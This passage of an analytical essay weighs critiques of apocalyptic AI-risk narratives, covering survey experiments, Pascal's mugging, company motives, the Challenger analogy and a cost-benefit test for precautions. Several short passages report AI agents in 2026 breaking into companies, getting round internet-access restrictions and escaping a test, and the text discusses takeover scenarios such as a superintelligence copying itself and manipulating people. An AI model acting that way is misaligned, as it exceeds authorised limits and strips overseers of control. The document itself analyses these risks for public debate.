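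Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

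The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the risk of false positives among the dozens of hypotheses they were testing. There was no drop in the larger third experiment.

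This is good evidence against the simplest form of Lennard's argument, though five headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. A person can also worry more about everything at once, but parliaments have fixed time and foundations have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

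The literary scholar O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that apocalyptic framing has distorted how governments assess AI risk. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same order because it also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They add that in September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

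Both sides rely on selected examples, and neither can say what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, who wrote the reply with six others, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI. A proper test would compare the money and staff that regulators gave to each kind of harm before and after the warnings became prominent. Without such a test, the claim about governments remains plausible but unproven.

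### Fatalism and extreme measures

Apocalyptic beliefs might also change what people are willing to do. People who think the end is certain have no reason to try to prevent it, but those who think it is near and preventable may accept almost any measure. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues examined both possibilities in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a questionnaire. Respondents say how soon they think the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine power will cause it, how much influence they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

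The researchers then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each participant read about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, extreme action included imposing martial law or devoting 10% of the country's GDP to the problem, roughly three times what it spends on defence.

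Nearly a third of the participants expected the world to end in their lifetime, and they saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the risks more seriously, whereas those who expected God to cause it were less supportive of extreme preventive measures. These patterns held when Billet's team controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracies. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action, which puzzled the researchers.

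Yudkowsky and Soares describe an end that could come soon and that people would cause. In the survey, both beliefs were associated with alarm but not with resignation, so the charge of fatalism applies better to people who expect God to end the world than to people who expect a company to do so. Despair can still have secular sources. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who see no shared future are less likely to support policies such as higher taxes to cut carbon emissions.

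The claim that alarm leads to extreme measures has more support, but willingness to take extreme action doesn't always reflect a distorted view of the risk. If a disaster is likely and spending 10% of GDP would prevent it, that may be a reasonable price. The survey measured correlations between people's beliefs and attitudes, so it could not show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, or that anyone was overreacting to the actual size of a risk.

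Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which 8% of people worldwide named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse. Few of them seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Some of the Americans who expect to see the end of the world may hold that belief with as little effect on their lives.

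Dario Amodei fears AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he urged people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people in the debate became the most prominent and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. By 2026, politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although he believed the real danger was much closer than it had been in 2023.

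He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power, which he says rests on a vague argument about incentives, not a proof. He accepts the weaker claim that AI systems pick up many strange behaviours in training, some of which could be both persistent and destructive. He therefore considers the danger real even if nobody can say exactly how it would arise, and wants limited rules now, with stronger ones if better evidence of a specific danger appears.

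Amodei offers only his impression that religious language caused the backlash. The money at stake in AI and a change of government in Washington could also explain it. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei narrows the range of permissible action and attacks "anyone who speaks too plainly". Amodei runs a company that a moratorium would stop, so he benefits if people see one as extreme. Still, he had said stronger evidence would justify stronger action, and he called for a slowdown in September, after AI agents broke into real companies that summer.

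### Tiny chances and vast losses

Critics also complain that extinction is such a large loss that people stop asking how likely it is. Philosophers illustrate this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom developed and published in 2009. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite.

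In one version, an unarmed stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10²⁰ people in another universe if he doesn't get it. Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger is telling the truth. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, is then

10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁰ = 100,000 lives

and simple arithmetic says that he should pay. If he still refuses, the stranger can add more zeros to the threat at no cost. Philosophers disagree about how to repair the calculation, but a rule that lets a stranger take all of somebody's money by naming a bigger number can't be right.

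Now take Hubinger's figure of 10% and count only the eight billion people alive today:

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million lives

A measure that reduced the chance of AI killing everyone from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average. Unlike Pascal's mugging, which depends entirely on the enormous number of lives the stranger threatens, this argument depends mostly on the probability. If no loss could count as more than a million lives, a 10% chance of extinction would still mean an expected loss of 100,000 lives, but the stranger's threat would shrink to a billionth of a life, which isn't worth five dollars.

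The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, likewise replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A critic can still argue that 10% is far too high, but that dispute is about evidence, not Pascal's mugging.

The objection does apply to some arguments about AI. Suppose a charity says that a $1,000 donation would lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵, and that this is a bargain because 10³⁰ people might live in the future. Even if the overall risk is 10%, the donor should be wary, because the charity is asking her to act on a tiny probability of helping a huge number of possible people.

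### Salvation or ruin

Lennard also objects to the structure of the story, in which humanity approaches a threshold that leads to either total destruction or salvation. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to extinction, 25% to disasters that most people survive, 50% to a mixture of gains and losses, and 20% to a very good future. If an interviewer asks her whether AI will bring doom or paradise, neither word fits the middle two outcomes, which make up three quarters of her forecast. Because the question has no category for survivable disasters, she could count them as doom and say 30%, or leave them out and say 5%, without changing her forecast.

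Definitions can have a similar effect. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean extinction, though they note that philosophers also include a permanent collapse of civilisation and an irreversible dystopia. This narrower definition makes the discussion clearer but leaves out futures in which people survive under a permanent dictatorship. Bostrom's 2002 definition is much broader. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that it puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable future without major technological progress.

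Stories with two endings also tend to leave out gradual harm, which has no decisive moment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can worsen other existential risks. For example, governments that trusted one another less because of fake videos might handle a nuclear crisis badly. People who worry about extinction therefore have their own reasons to reduce some of the present harms that Lennard says they ignore.

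It is less clear that the story changes anyone's estimates. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell such wonderful stories about superintelligence that it becomes easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show "where the greatest risk lies". Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily picture, so it is reasonable to suspect that such stories distort estimates. But many warnings describe more than two possible outcomes. Amodei, for example, treats uncontrolled AI, the use of AI for mass destruction, seizures of power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of very fast change as separate problems.

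### Builders who warn

Some critics are more concerned with who benefits from apocalyptic framing than with how the public reacts to it. Ball accuses the technology companies of cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations nobody else can understand. In this myth, AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses, so their warnings also flatter them. O'Sullivan says that the leaders of AI companies have cast themselves as "humanity’s reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people.

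Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in their book *The AI Con*, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, which quotes the line, reports that Bender and Hanna consider some of the warnings sincere and others a showy way to attract investors. It also describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant Alexa+ killing him in several ways, a joke that Amazon evidently thought would help sell the product.

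Several people have given up money or jobs to make these warnings, which they would not do if the warnings were mainly advertising. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity away. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted alarm as publicity would have little reason to do that.

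These cases show that some employees are sincere, but they are weak evidence about the executives who stay. The pauses of 2026 are better evidence about the companies. In August OpenAI announced it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused more of the work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined it.

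Shelving a product loses a company sales and may help its rivals, so it is much harder to explain as advertising than a speech is. But most of the pauses were short and came in the months after the companies' own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Fear of lawsuits and public anger could have been enough to cause them. The pauses also don't resolve O'Sullivan's complaint about authority, because each company decided for itself when to stop, what counted as safe and when to start again. His complaint supports giving outside inspectors real power, which people can favour whether they think the danger is large or small.

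The critics disagree about what the companies gain. O'Sullivan thinks talk of extinction helps them avoid regulation. The political scientist Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, thinks the companies want safety regulation because it would make competing harder for new firms. Each may be right about some companies, but if a critic treats both support for regulation and resistance to it as signs of self-interest, nothing a company does could prove the critic wrong. Companies also have an obvious interest in reassuring people. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

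### Dismissing what sounds absurd

People can also underestimate a danger because it reminds them of a film. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this among the ways public discussion of AI could fail, because people may take planning for safe AI less seriously than they should if it sounds like exciting fiction. In the September debate with Beth Singler, Steven Croft complained that politicians had ignored warnings about AI for a decade. He did not show that they had found the warnings absurd, but a busy minister can easily put off a problem that sounds like science fiction.

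Dismissing claims that sound absurd is a useful first step in judging risks, but it works badly for new technology because people often find things absurd only because they are unfamiliar. The harm a mistake could do also matters. Under Price's rule, "big bang, low bar", the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill people. The night before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in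 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman later asked engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price accuses the journal *Nature* of a similar mistake. In 2023 its editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" from AI and told people to discuss actual risks instead. Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure when many leading AI researchers disagreed with them. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept for the whole species. Even the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project is 12,000 times that rate.

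One weakness of the comparison with *Challenger*, which Price partly admits, is that Thiokol's engineers knew the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligence. His rule also identifies only when a danger deserves serious attention, not whether any particular precaution is worth taking.

Lindsay starts from a good criticism but becomes overconfident. He points out that officials and companies have strong incentives to exaggerate threats, as when people in computer security talk about catastrophic cyberwar and neglect ordinary espionage. But he also puts the chance of artificial general intelligence appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", largely because computers "don’t give a damn" about anything. A machine might not need to care about its work to do AI research. An estimate near zero also needs far stronger evidence than an estimate of 10%,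 and the motives of people who make the opposite claim don't provide that evidence.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the reasons that sceptics commonly give in the media, and wrote them out in steps to see whether the conclusions follow. Besides the argument about distraction, they considered one from human frailty:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice.
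2. People can therefore reduce the threat by correcting those failings.
3. They have good reasons to correct them anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

They reply that the sceptic's premise, that an AI takeover would result from human failings, is either doubtful or uninformative. Many researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If the sceptic also counts their failure to coordinate as a human failing, then every accident with any technology results from human failings, and the premise is no help in understanding AI. People may also need to study a takeover to find out which failings would lead to one. This is a good reply to the sceptic's conclusion, but the practical advice still holds, because careful companies and competent regulators would reduce most of the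 risks under discussion.

Another common argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decide not to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it depends on, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. Steven Pinker advises people simply not to build a "Doomsday Computer". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

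Swoboda and colleagues think that chances to intervene after a superintelligence exists are nearly worthless, because it could copy itself elsewhere, break into computer networks and manipulate people. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop.

Their argument about the decision to build a superintelligence is stronger than their argument about what comes later. They infer from the definition of a superintelligence that it would overcome every obstacle, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny, and they say little about systems only slightly more capable than today's, which people might still be able to stop. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to each side, since the agents escaped from their test but did not stop people from reading their records afterwards.

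### Correcting both errors

People who assess the risks of dams, aircraft or medicines separate a vague danger into specific scenarios. Doing the same for AI would help, since one word such as "doom" can cover several problems with different causes. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment on whether working through concrete stories helps people think of more kinds of harm. Without stories, 79% of the harms that participants named fell into three of 17 categories: worse health, loss of services or benefits, and invasion of privacy. By a standard measure of variety, their answers were as diverse as if they had been spread evenly over five categories. The equivalent was nearly eight for people who read stories and 13 for people who also discussed them. Stories about the future can therefore widen people's view of a risk as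 well as narrow it, if there are enough different ones.

The table applies the method to four of Amodei's categories. The signs and costs are examples.

| Scenario | A sign that it is getting closer | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems escape control | Agents keep a hidden operation running inside a company | Slower research and delayed products | Possibly permanent loss of control |
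| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Beginners do much better at dangerous laboratory work with AI than without it | Scientists lose access to useful tools | A pandemic |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | AI replaces officials or soldiers who could have refused an order | Less efficient government | A lasting dictatorship |
| The economy changes faster than people can adapt | Employment falls sharply in the occupations that use AI most | Money spent on support that nobody needed | Mass unemployment and unrest |

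Each scenario needs its own probability, even if that is a wide range such as 1% to 20%. Amodei advises people to acknowledge uncertainty, but his "decent chance" that very powerful AI will arrive within one or two years is as vague as Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster. A number makes it harder for people who repeat a claim to turn "possible" into "certain" or "ridiculous".

Assessors also decide in advance which observations would change their estimates. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated but would not rule out a catastrophe. The committee noted that there were no early-warning indicators for the sudden spread of dangerous capabilities. Without such indicators, alarmed people and sceptics can both interpret new models or quiet years as support for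 what they already believe.

Finally, assessors compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, f the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking if p × f × L is greater than C, or

p > C/(f × L)

If extinction would kill eight billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, well below the figure that American regulators use, the loss L is $8,000 trillion. An inspection system that costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above 0.0125%. A long moratorium that costs the world $50 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only above 1.25%. The median sceptic's 0.12% would therefore justify the inspections but not the moratorium, and Hubinger's 10% would justify both.

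A false alarm can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If the moratorium also delayed medicines that would have saved ten million people, its cost would rise to $60 trillion and the threshold to 1.5%. The threshold depends even more on how well the moratorium works. If several countries ignored it and it removed only 5% of the risk, the threshold would be 15%, so even someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% should look for a better plan.
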